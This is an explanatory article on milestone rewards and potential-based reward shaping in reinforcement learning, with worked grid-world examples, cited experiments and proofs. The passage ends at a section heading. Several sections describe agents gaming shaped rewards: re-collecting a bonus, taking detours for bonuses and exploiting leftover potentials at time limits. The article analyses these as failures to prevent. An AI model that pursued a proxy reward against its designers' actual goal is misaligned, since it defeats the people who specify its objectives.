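# Milestone rewards in sparse-reward reinforcement learning: how they speed up learning and how they mislead agents

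## What is a milestone reward, and why add one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. A designer writes a rule that assigns numerical rewards to events in the agent's environment, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. In many tasks, the natural rule gives a reward only at the end, such as when a player wins or loses a game. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach a rewarded outcome, so it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add milestone rewards, which are one-time bonuses for steps along the way, such as picking up a key or opening a door. These bonuses can help the agent learn a task it otherwise couldn't, but they can also teach it to pursue the bonuses at the expense of the task.

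The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. At each time step the environment is in some state *s*. In a small grid world, the state might consist of the agent's square, the direction it faces, what it carries and whether the door is open. The agent chooses an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward *r*, which may be zero. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a terminal state or a time limit. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which generally assigns a probability to each action in each state.

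Rewards arrive at different times, so to compare policies we need a way to add them up. The return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state *s* under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) gives the expected return when the agent first takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state, and a greedy policy takes whichever action has the highest Q-value. An agent with the Q-function of an optimal policy acts optimally by being greedy, which is why many algorithms learn Q-values and derive the policy from them.

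### A task that pays only at the exit

Suppose an agent is in a room with a key and a locked door, and the exit is behind the door. The agent can step forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a key or open a door. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the exit. This is the task reward, which represents what the designer wants. It is also a sparse reward, because it is zero on almost every step.

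Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, used milestone rewards in mazes built with MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. In a second version of each maze, they added a reward of 2 for picking up a key and 2 for opening a door, each at most once per episode. Suppose the quickest route takes the key with the third action, opens the door with the sixth and reaches the exit with the tenth. The route's return is 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9, under the task reward alone. It is 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.9⁵ + 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 6.7, with the two bonuses.

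Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms, shows why the sparse version is hard. The agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values, which all start at zero in this example. After each action, it moves the estimate for that state and action towards *r* plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. If *r* and every estimate in the next state are zero, the target is also zero and the table does not change. The table can therefore still be all zeros after a thousand episodes.

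An agent that picks at random among five actions is much more likely to reach the key than the exit. Its chance of producing one particular ten-action route to the exit is about one in 9.8 million, while its chance of producing the first three actions of that route, which end at the key, is one in 125. The true odds of reaching the exit are far better than the first figure, because real episodes run much longer than ten steps and many less direct routes also end there.

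When an agent first reaches the goal by chance, only its estimate for the last step changes. It needs later visits to carry that information back to the start, one action at a time. Working out which actions in an episode caused its result is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the reward moves further away.

A standard learner fails on even somewhat longer versions of the task. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, on three MiniGrid tasks that give a reward only at the end. In one of them, the key to the last door is behind another locked door. The network made no progress on any of the three.

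Rewards in video games can be much further away. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), experienced players of Minecraft, a building and exploration game, take 20 minutes on average, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to obtain a diamond. Even with γ at 0.997, a reward 24,000 steps away shrinks by a factor of roughly 10³¹, so the diamond has effectively no value to an agent at the start of the game.

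Rare rewards are not the only source of difficulty, though. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define reward density as the share of all possible transitions whose reward exceeds the base reward, which is usually zero. They built a map with 101 transitions, 3 of them rewarded, and closed up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the density slightly, but an agent exploring at random found the exit less often. One purpose-built map cannot establish a general rule, but it shows that a task can get harder as its reward density rises.

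Molinghen and Lenaerts attribute the difficulty to necessary steps that earn no reward. Their main test is a cooperative grid world in which agents must block laser beams for one another but earn no reward for getting past a beam. Two algorithms designed to discover subgoals on their own did no better there than a simpler method without subgoal discovery. Once the researchers rewarded the crossings, both algorithms completed the task. This argument for milestone rewards is more precise than pointing to sparse rewards in general, because it specifies that the bonus belongs on the necessary step that would otherwise go unrewarded.

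### Four kinds of added reward

Reward shaping means adding rewards to the task reward to make learning easier. Milestone rewards are one form of it, and people easily confuse them with three other forms that give the agent quite different incentives.

An agent receives a milestone reward only the first time it reaches a chosen event in an episode. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used twelve milestone rewards to train their Dreamer agent to find diamonds in Minecraft. The agent received +1 for its first log, plank, stick and so on, through to the iron pickaxe and the diamond. It often needed several of an item to progress, but only the first one earned a reward.

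An agent receives a repeatable subgoal reward every time it reaches the subgoal. Zhai and colleagues illustrate the difference between repeatable and one-time rewards with Dota 2, a team battle game on which OpenAI trained agents using a reward function that included both. The agent received 0.006 each time it gained gold, and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying an enemy tower, which can happen only once per tower. In the key-and-door task, a repeatable reward would give the agent 2 for every pick-up, and so an incentive to drop the key and pick it up again.

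A distance-to-goal reward gives the agent a reward at every step based on how close it seems to be to finishing. The simplest version counts the squares left to the exit. Creus Castanver and colleagues instead used CLIP, an image-and-text model, to score how closely a picture of the grid matched a sentence describing the finished task. Agents trained on that score made no progress on any of the MiniGrid tasks tested. The researchers suspect that CLIP interprets such abstract pictures poorly, so the result is evidence only against this measure of distance, not against distance rewards in general.

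A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and requires no information about where the goal is. If the agent has seen neither before, it gets as large a bonus for finding an unexplored corner as for finding the key. In the simplest form, the training program counts visits to each state and gives a smaller bonus as the count grows. Other versions train a neural network to make predictions about what the agent sees and base the bonus on its errors, since the network should predict familiar places well. Creus Castanver and colleagues gave their deep Q-network a bonus of this second type, and it still failed on the three harder tasks.

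### Why "first time only" needs memory

Rewarding a milestone only "the first time in an episode" requires knowing which milestones the agent has already reached. In the mazes of Zhai and colleagues, the current state shows this, because the agent cannot drop a key and an open door cannot lock again. An agent that holds the key has already taken it and cannot take it again, so no extra record of past milestones is needed.

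*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) uses a version of the task in which a key can drop to an adjacent square after pick-up with probability 0.05. An agent with empty hands and a key in front of it earns 2 if it is picking up the key for the first time and 0 if it is doing so for the second time. The squares, the key and the door look the same in both cases, so the reward depends on history and the Markov condition fails.

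The program that gives the bonuses can record which ones it has already given, but the agent does not see that record. If half its visits to that situation come before the first pick-up, a Q-learner will estimate the immediate reward at about 1, which never matches the reward it actually receives. It may also overrate dropping the key, because dropping it leads back to a situation where the agent expects a reward.

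One remedy is to add the list to the state. A completion flag is a bit that switches from 0 to 1 when the agent reaches a milestone and stays at 1 until the episode ends. With one flag for the key and one for the door, the two situations become different states, each with a definite reward. Hafner and colleagues did essentially this in Minecraft, where their agent observed both its current inventory and the highest count of each item it had held since the episode began. The current inventory alone would not have been enough, because a player who turns a log into planks no longer has the log.

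The other remedy is a reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced. It is a small automaton that runs beside the environment. It has a finite set of states, one of them the starting state, along with a rule that says which event moves it from one state to another and a rule that says what each move pays. A separate labelling function inspects every step in the environment and reports the events, such as "the agent has picked up the key". For the key-and-door task the machine looks like this:

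| Machine state | Progress so far | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | none | agent picks up the key | u₁ | 2 |
| u₁ | key taken at least once | agent opens the door | u₂ | 2 |
| u₂ | door opened | agent reaches the exit | u₃ (end) | 10 |

Every other event leaves the machine's state unchanged and gives no reward. If the agent drops the key while the machine is in u₁ and picks it up again, the machine has no transition for that event, so the second pick-up gives no reward.

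The agent must see the machine's state *u* as well as the environment's state *s*. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the reward may depend on history if the state is *s* alone, but depends only on the present if the state is the pair (s, u). The pair defines an ordinary Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to find optimal policies keeps that guarantee. In the example, the agent needs both states because u₁ records that it has taken the key at some point, while *s* records whether it is still holding the key.

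A designer can also make the reward machine track whether the agent has the key now, rather than whether it has ever picked it up. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) has a three-state machine for a task that ends at the door, and its middle state means "holds the key". In the machine that Creus Castanver and colleagues used for MiniGrid's key-and-door task, the agent gets a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key. Losing the key gives a reward of -0.2 and returns the machine to its start state. This is not strictly a milestone reward, because an agent that loses the key, and the 0.2 with it, can earn the reward again. The case of a lost key is easy to forget. The language model that wrote these machines left it out of its first attempt at a related task, UnlockPickup, and a person had to point out the gap.

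Flags and reward machines differ mainly in size. With *n* flags, each environment state can split into as many as 2ⁿ versions, or 4,096 for twelve milestones. A reward machine needs only *n* + 1 states if the milestones come in a fixed order, but if they can come in any order, it needs a state for each combination and loses this advantage. A reward machine also has finite memory, so it cannot count without limit how often something has happened. Milestone rewards don't require this, because they depend only on whether the event has occurred.

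Even without bonuses, an agent may need a record of its progress when the task reward depends on what happened earlier. In a coffee delivery task, for example, the agent should be rewarded for reaching the office only if it has already fetched the coffee. In *Learning Reward Structure with Subtasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang tested learners on eight such tasks in an office and a simplified Minecraft. Plain Q-learning, which had no record of completed subtasks, did not learn the optimal policy.

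### Mandatory and optional milestones

A milestone is mandatory if it lies on every successful path and optional if it lies on only some. If a single locked door stands between the agent and the exit, taking the key and opening the door are both mandatory. Molinghen and Lenaerts express this idea with graphs, defining a bottleneck as a smallest set of transitions whose removal would cut every path from the start to the goal. Taking the key is a bottleneck because the agent can't reach the exit without it.

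Zhai and colleagues also built mazes with three routes to the exit, each blocked by its own locked doors. An agent has to open at least one door to get out, but no particular door is required, so a bonus for opening a given door rewards the agent for taking that route. They consider this the more common situation in practice. In Dota 2, for example, three towers guard each road to the enemy base, and a team has to break through along only one road.

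The distinction matters because the bonus changes the objective the agent maximises. A learning algorithm receives one number per step and maximises the discounted sum, and it cannot separate the task reward from the bonus within that number. For example, a spare key, also worth 2, might lie in the room beyond the door. An agent that has just come through the door, four actions from the exit, earns a discounted return of 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29, by walking straight there. If it fetches the spare key with its second action and reaches the exit with its sixth, it earns 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 7.70. The detour is now optimal, although the key opens nothing and the task reward alone would favour the direct route by 7.29 to 5.90. Potential-based shaping prevents this by adding rewards in a way that provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but a plain one-time bonus has no such guarantee.

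## How much faster do agents learn with milestone rewards?

Milestone rewards can speed up learning in two ways. They give a randomly exploring agent something to find before the end of the task, and they shorten the chain of updates that links a reward to the actions that led to it. In an idealised task, the training saved by easier exploration grows exponentially with the number of stages. Shorter chains save less training, but the savings can be calculated exactly for simple environments. Experiments show both effects at once, and in one small maze milestone rewards cut the training needed at least fourfold.

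### Finding a reward by chance

Suppose a task has four stages in a row, and an agent acting at random gets through each stage one time in ten. The agent completes all four about once in 10,000 episodes (10 × 10 × 10 × 10), so if only finishing the task earns a reward, it needs about 10,000 episodes on average to get its first one.

Now suppose the agent earns a bonus at the end of each stage, and that it masters a stage as soon as it has earned the bonus once. It needs about ten episodes to find the first bonus. From then on it gets through the first stage every time, so it needs about ten more to find the next bonus. Finding all four takes about 40 episodes. With a fifth stage, the agent would need about 50 episodes with the bonuses and 100,000 without them.

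Real agents don't master a stage after one success, but milestone rewards still greatly speed up learning under less generous assumptions. If an agent repeats each learned stage correctly only nine times in ten, it finds all four bonuses after about 47 episodes. If it needs 20 successes to learn each stage, it takes about 800 episodes, still far fewer than the 10,000 it would need to reach the final reward once without milestone rewards.

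A more doubtful assumption is that the agent gets only one chance at each stage per episode. In a small maze with a generous time limit, an agent can pass a door many times and still go through it eventually. Multiplying the chances fits better where a mistake ends the attempt. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* does this for an Atari game. To get the first key, the player has to go down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of these five moves, so it is far smaller than any one of them. OpenAI adds that reinforcement learning has trouble finding long sequences of actions but works well for shorter ones. It used a recorded demonstration to solve this, but a bonus after each ladder would also break the long sequence into short ones.

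### How far a reward has to travel back

An agent that has found the exit still has to work out which actions led there. Zhai and colleagues measured this part of the problem with synchronous value iteration, a procedure that doesn't need to explore because it computes the value of every state from a complete map of the environment.

The procedure starts with every value at zero and then makes repeated sweeps through the states. In sweep *k* + 1, it updates each state *s* by the rule

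V_{k+1}(s) = max over actions *a* of [r(s, a) + γV_k(s′)],

where s′ is the state that action *a* leads to. Every calculation in a sweep uses the values from the sweep before, so the effect of a reward moves back exactly one step at a time. Zhai and colleagues count how many sweeps it takes before a greedy agent can get from the start to the exit.

If only the exit gives a reward, B, then after *k* sweeps a state *d* steps from the exit has the value γ^(d−1)B if *d* is at most *k*, and zero otherwise. An agent at the start has no reason to prefer one action over another until the exit's reward has propagated back to it. The number of sweeps needed therefore equals the distance from start to exit, which is eight in the example of a 4-by-4 grid with walls.

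Adding two mandatory milestones to the same grid reduces this to three sweeps. To see why, suppose the agent is in a straight corridor with the exit eight steps from the start. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. The agent also gets a bonus of 2 for passing each of two gates, the first on its third step and the second on its fifth. Each gate closes behind the agent. The table gives the value of each position, numbered by its distance in steps from the start.

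| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit reward only, after 3 sweeps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| With bonuses, after 1 sweep | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| With bonuses, after 2 sweeps | 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| With bonuses, after 3 sweeps | 1.62 | 1.8 | 3.62 | 1.8 | 2 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

After three sweeps, the start's value is 1.62, which reflects only the first bonus. Its final value will be about 7.7, including the later bonus and the exit. The agent can already reach the exit, even though the start's value doesn't yet include it, because each position has a positive value that comes from the next reward ahead. The agent walks to the first gate, which closes behind it, then to the second gate and then to the exit.

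Zhai and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent must pass milestones m₁ to m_N in that order, the number of sweeps it needs equals the longest gap between consecutive milestones, counting the start and the exit as milestones. They also prove that the greedy agent then takes the shortest path, as it would with the exit reward alone. Their formula implies that *N* milestones can reduce the number of sweeps by a factor of at most *N* + 1, a maximum reached only when the gaps are equal. This saving is much smaller than the exponential one in the exploration arithmetic.

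The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result. It also assumes that all the bonuses are equal, although they can differ from the exit's reward, and that the agent can reach each milestone at most once per episode, as with the gates in the corridor, so it can't linger at one to collect its bonus again. Zhai and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over directly to games such as Dota 2 or Montezuma's Revenge, which break some of these conditions. They left environments with random outcomes to later work.

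Optional milestones are harder to analyse because the nearest bonus may not lie on the best route. Zhai and colleagues prove that after n sweeps, an agent with no direct way to the exit will head for the nearest milestone it can reach, where n is the number of steps to that milestone. They have to limit the exit's reward relative to the bonuses, because a large reward further away could otherwise draw the agent away from the nearest milestone.

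The conditions for this theorem are very narrow. With γ at 0.9, the milestones have to be at least 22 actions apart, and at that spacing the exit reward can be at most about 1.1 times the milestone bonus. The theorem also gives a range of reward ratios for milestones that are closer together, but no ratio satisfies it. If the milestones are four actions apart, for example, the exit reward would have to be both more than 2.9 times the bonus and less than 0.17 times the bonus. The range is empty because the published proof reverses an inequality. Zhai and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and that agents succeed under broader ones. The evidence that optional milestones speed up learning therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

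A count of sweeps also doesn't translate into a count of episodes, because a learning agent has no map and can update its estimates only for the states it visits. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) analyzes how much experience a hierarchical learner needs. This learner is given subproblems by the designer and learns how to solve and combine them. For tasks with sparse rewards, the paper proves a guarantee that the learner can find a near-optimal policy from fewer samples than the guarantee for a comparable learner that treats the task as a whole. The hierarchical learner earns no bonuses for solving subproblems, so the result supports dividing up a task more than it supports milestone rewards in particular.

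### Results in small mazes

Zhai and colleagues tested ordinary Q-learning, which has to explore, in two of their MiniGrid mazes. The first was a 7-by-7 maze with a single path. Agents could earn 10 for reaching the exit and, in the version with bonuses, 1 for each of several marked squares along the way. The second, 3-Door, was one of the three-route mazes described earlier, with a 9-by-9 grid and the same rewards for keys, doors and the exit.

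For each combination of maze, reward scheme and training length, 100 agents trained separately and were then tested once each. An agent won if it reached the exit.

| Maze | Training episodes | Wins in 100, exit reward only | Wins in 100, with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | 18 | 6 | 59 |
| Single path | 24 | 7 | 82 |
| Single path | 30 | 6 | 95 |
| Single path | 36 | 10 | 100 |
| 3-Door | 40 | 3 | 90 |
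| 3-Door | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| 3-Door | 120 | 43 | 100 |
| 3-Door | 160 | 74 | 100 |

Each figure comes from 100 separately trained agents, so chance can't explain gaps this large. In 3-Door, agents with bonuses won 90 times after 40 episodes, while agents without them won only 74 times after 160. The bonuses therefore cut the training needed for a 90% win rate by more than a factor of four. The single-path maze results don't allow a similar estimate because they stop before the agents without bonuses had made much progress.

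These savings are far smaller than the 250-fold saving in the exploration arithmetic, where 40 episodes replaced 10,000. The mazes are small, and an agent that wanders long enough will often find the exit without help. The agents in 3-Door were clearly learning from the exit reward alone, and more training would probably have brought them close to a perfect score. The bonuses sped up learning but weren't necessary for it. They might be necessary in harder tasks, such as the longer MiniGrid tasks on which the deep Q-network mentioned earlier made no progress.

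All the agents chose a random action 80% of the time during training (an exploration rate of 0.8). The bonuses could influence only the other 20% of their actions, so they probably changed where the agents went less than they would have in a typical training run. Much of the gain may therefore have come from shorter chains of updates. Zhai and colleagues didn't test this, and an experiment that varied the exploration rate would give a clearer answer.

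Zhai and colleagues also trained three deep learners, a deep Q-network, A2C and PPO, on images of the same mazes. A2C and PPO adjust a neural network that chooses actions directly rather than deriving the policy from Q-values. They report a similar benefit from bonuses for all three, measured by the average number of steps an agent took to reach the exit. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Q-learning because they trained only ten networks per condition, tested each one ten times, and present the results as curves without giving a figure for the speed-up.

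Agents learned faster in 3-Door even though its milestones are optional and too close together for the theorem to apply. They had no guarantee of finding the shortest route, and in a related four-door maze, the same bonuses led agents to settle on a longer one. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Tiered Reward*, also report fast learning with several tabular and deep algorithms. Their method ranks states in tiers rather than giving a one-time reward for each event, so their results support the broader claim that intermediate rewards speed up learning.

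### Where and when the bonus arrives

Adding more bonuses doesn't always make learning faster. In the eight-step corridor, bonuses for the first, second and third steps would leave a gap of five steps before the exit, so value iteration would need five sweeps. A single bonus for the fourth step would leave two gaps of four steps, so value iteration would need only four sweeps.

Molinghen and Lenaerts argue more generally against using reward frequency to measure difficulty. In their experiment described earlier, a random agent found the exit less often as reward density rose. They ran the agent for 200,000 steps on each version of the map, with episodes limited to 12, 13 or 14 steps.

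Their paper is inconsistent about the direction of this result. The main text says the exit rate falls as reward sparsity increases, but the figure caption says it falls as reward density increases. The caption must be right, because closing *n* of the unrewarded transitions gives a density of 3/(101 − *n*), which rises with *n*. The paper's conclusion also refers to rising density. If the main text were correct, the result would be what most researchers already expect and wouldn't support the paper's argument.

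Closing four transitions raises the density by only about 4%, from 0.0297 to 0.0309, by removing useful moves. The test added no bonuses, so its result isn't evidence that extra bonuses slow an agent down.

Molinghen and Lenaerts propose looking instead for zero-incentive dynamics. A task has these dynamics at a bottleneck if no transition through it gives more than the base reward. In the key-and-door task, when the agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit, picking up the key and opening the door both fit this definition.

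Two algorithms that find subgoals for themselves, MASER and HAVEN, failed in the laser-blocking task, so they did not make milestone rewards at these bottlenecks unnecessary. MASER picks states with high expected returns as subgoals and gives agents an extra reward for reaching them. HAVEN trains a higher-level agent to choose subgoals for the others. Molinghen and Lenaerts trained both for 4 million steps with 16 random seeds, and neither did better than VDN, a simpler method that trains a team by adding up its members' Q-values.

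They suspect that MASER and HAVEN can use subgoals only if reaching them already earns a reward. This would be circular, because crossing a laser beam doesn't raise an agent's expected return until the team has learned to turn crossings into rewards, which the algorithms are supposed to help it do. The explanation fits their finding that both algorithms completed the task once crossings earned a bonus. However, VDN and the other methods they tested also succeeded with the bonuses, so the result doesn't show exactly what went wrong in MASER and HAVEN.

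Their last experiment varied the timing of bonuses while keeping the number of bonuses the same. On a smaller map, agents had to cross two laser beams to reach the exits. The first time each agent crossed each beam, the team received a bonus after a delay of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps. If an episode ran out of time, the team received any outstanding bonuses immediately, so longer delays didn't reduce the number of bonuses. The researchers used VDN with 30 random seeds and gave the bonuses through potential-based shaping. Each agent could also see how many steps had passed since it crossed each beam, so late bonuses depended only on information available to it.

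Agents that received bonuses without delay learned a good policy much faster than agents that received no bonuses. Shorter delays led to better policies. Molinghen and Lenaerts present these results as curves with 95% confidence intervals and don't estimate how much each extra step of delay slows learning or worsens the policy. Episodes lasted at most 28 steps, and the longest delay was only a seventh of that.

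Value iteration suggests why such short delays could matter. If the bonus for crossing a beam three steps away is paid four steps late, it is effectively seven steps away, and its value has to propagate back through four actions that did nothing to earn it. A delay can therefore undo part of the benefit of placing a milestone nearby. The experiment covers one map and one algorithm, but it kept the number of bonuses the same, so it supports the conclusion that where and when a bonus arrives matter more than how often the agent receives one.

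## When does a bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

An added reward cannot change which policy is best if its discounted total is the same whatever the agent does. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a simple formula for rewards with this property, which designers can use to reward milestones. Under this formula, later penalties cancel the bonus by the end of the episode, so it doesn't help some learning algorithms. An ordinary milestone reward is not cancelled and may change which policy is best, although in some tasks it does no harm.

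### The theorem and its proof

The formula starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. Designers usually choose the numbers to express how promising each state is, but the theorem holds for any choice. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the task reward plus an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, a property that researchers call policy invariance.

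The proof is a matter of adding up the extra rewards. In an episode that runs through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, they change the return by

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, and so does every other pair of neighbouring terms. A sum that collapses like this is a telescoping sum. As Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, only the two ends remain:

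shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has a potential of zero, the difference is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that never ends, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds that the argument holds for any environment dynamics, so a designer can use the formula without knowing them.

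The same sum applies from the middle of an episode. From any state *s*, the remaining extra rewards add up to −Φ(s), so the shaped Q-value of an action is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the best action does not change.

### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have the potential-based form, it changes the optimal policy for at least one combination of transitions and task rewards, but not necessarily for all of them.

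For example, suppose two corridors lead from the same start to the same exit in four steps each, and the agent gets a bonus of 2 on the second step of the left one. No potential function can reproduce this bonus, because potential-based shaping would add the same amount, γ⁴Φ(exit) − Φ(start), to both routes, while the bonus adds 1.8 to the left route and nothing to the right.

Now suppose that arriving by the left corridor earns a task reward of 10 and arriving by the right earns 11. With γ at 0.9 and no bonus, the right corridor is worth 8.02 and the left 7.29. The bonus raises the left corridor's value to 9.09, making it the preferred route. If arriving by the right earned 20 instead, that corridor would be worth 14.58 and would still be preferred. The bonus changes the best route only if the reward on the right is between 10 and about 12.5.

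A designer who knows the task in advance can therefore use more kinds of bonus than the theorem suggests. Grześ points out that the published proofs of the converse rest on specially constructed counterexamples, and that other kinds of shaping can be safe for particular transition probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of each task. Potential-based shaping is safe even when the designer doesn't know the task in advance.

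### A milestone reward that the agent gives back

To turn milestone rewards into potential-based shaping, let Φ(s) be the total bonus for the milestones the agent has reached so far in the episode. It starts at zero, rises at each milestone and returns to zero when the episode ends. For Φ to be a function of the state, the state has to include a record of past milestones, such as the completion flags described earlier.

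Suppose an episode lasts six steps, γ is 0.9, and the agent reaches a milestone worth 2 on the third step.

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Extra reward | Discount weight | Discounted extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | +1.8 | 0.81 | +1.458 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.729 | −0.146 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.656 | −0.131 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.590 | −1.181 |

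The last column adds up to zero. Before discounting, the agent gains 1.8 at the milestone, loses 0.2 on each of the next two steps, and loses 2 at the end. Without the 0.2 deductions, the agent would benefit from delaying the final loss, because later losses count for less.

The agent keeps an ordinary milestone reward, which in the same episode would add 2 × 0.9², or 1.62, to the return. More generally, if the agent reaches milestone *i* on step tᵢ and receives a bonus of bᵢ, the bonuses add the sum of γ^(tᵢ−1)bᵢ to the return. That sum depends on which milestones the agent reaches and when, so the bonus is not potential-based and can make an inferior route look better.

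The milestone potential removes the incentive to fetch the spare key in the earlier example. When the agent comes through the door, Φ is 4, because it has taken one key and opened the door. Whatever it does next, the remaining extra rewards add up to −4. The direct route is worth 7.29 − 4 = 3.29 and the detour 5.90 − 4 = 1.90, so the direct route is best again.

Molinghen and Lenaerts used a variant of this potential to reward agents for crossing laser beams. Their potential is minus the number of crossings remaining, so it starts below zero and rises to zero. In the six-step example, the corresponding potential would go from −2 to 0. The agent would receive 0.2 on each of the first two steps, 2 at the milestone and nothing afterwards, for a discounted total of 2. If it never reached the milestone, it would receive 0.2 on each of the first five steps and 2 on the last, which also gives a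 discounted total of 2.

The shaping formula in Molinghen and Lenaerts's paper has *s* and *s′* the wrong way round. As printed, it would penalise a team for each crossing. Their agents learned faster with the shaping, so their program presumably uses the correct order.

### Conditions that are easy to break

The extra rewards cancel only if they use the same γ as the agent's return, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) stress in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. If a designer leaves γ out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent gains 2 at the milestone and loses 2 at the end. After discounting, the gain in the six-step episode is worth 1.62 and the loss only 1.18. This leaves the agent 0.44 ahead, and it could increase that surplus by delaying the end of the episode.

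The final state also needs a potential of zero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the shaped return as the original return plus a constant. In an episode that ends, the amount added also depends on the final state's potential. The agent's actions affect which state comes last, so a nonzero final potential could make that amount vary.

Grześ demonstrates the problem with a task that has two final states. The agent earns 100 for reaching the first and nothing for reaching the second, but their potentials are 10 and 1,000 respectively. If γ is 0.9 and the agent starts from a neighbouring state with zero potential, entering the first state yields 100 + 9 = 109 and entering the second yields 900. The agent makes the wrong choice for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero makes the rewards 100 and 0 again.

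Cancelling the extra reward on the last step, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, is not enough. In the table above, that would remove the reward of −2 and leave the agent 1.18 ahead. Giving every final state the same non-zero potential works without discounting, provided every episode reaches one of them. With discounting, the leftover term depends on the length of the episode, so a positive potential rewards the agent for finishing early and a negative one rewards it for finishing late.

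A non-zero final potential is not always harmful. When Molinghen and Lenaerts describe their shaping, they do not mention resetting the potential to zero if an agent dies with beams still to cross. If they left it below zero, failed episodes would score lower than they should, but successful ones would still end with a potential of zero, so the error would not make failure more attractive.

Time limits create final states that designers may overlook. If training stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, the state the agent is in at that point counts as final in Grześ's proof, so its potential must be zero for that episode. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. If the final potential isn't set to zero, an agent that picks up the key and then wanders until time runs out keeps the bonus.

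How much this matters depends on γ and the length of the episode. After 100 steps, a leftover bonus of 2 adds about 0.00005 to the return if γ is 0.9, but 0.73 if γ is 0.99. Grześ notes that earlier researchers concluded that invariance holds only as the horizon approaches infinity. This is true if the final potential isn't zero, but if it is zero, invariance holds for episodes of any length.

Resetting the potential at the cut-off is right for learners that assign no value to anything after it. Some programs instead treat a time limit as an interruption and add the learner's estimate of the reward that would have followed. Once learning has converged, that estimate contains −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term. These programs should leave the potential unchanged at the cut-off and reset it only at true endings.

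Potentials can also change during training, for instance when a program learns them from the agent's experience. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the program uses the potential each state had when the agent arrived there. Suppose the program raises the key's potential from 2 to 3 just after the agent picks up the key. On the next step the agent should receive 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, because the bonus for picking up the key was calculated with a potential of 2. If the program used 3 in both places, the agent would receive 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, and the terms would no longer cancel.

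This result contradicted a published view that the agent's policy could not settle before the potential function did. Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with random potentials that never settled. Their guarantee applies to the true Q-values, but a learner may have last updated its estimates for two actions in the same state under different potentials, which can temporarily put the estimates in the wrong order. Devlin and Kudenko argue that for a single agent, under the usual conditions for convergence, this affects only exploration.

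The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. But a task can have several equilibria, and shaping can influence which one the agents settle on. A non-zero final potential can also create a new equilibrium. Grześ gives a two-step game with outcomes worth 10, 9 and −10, in which a large enough potential on the worst outcome turns it into an equilibrium.

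### What invariance costs

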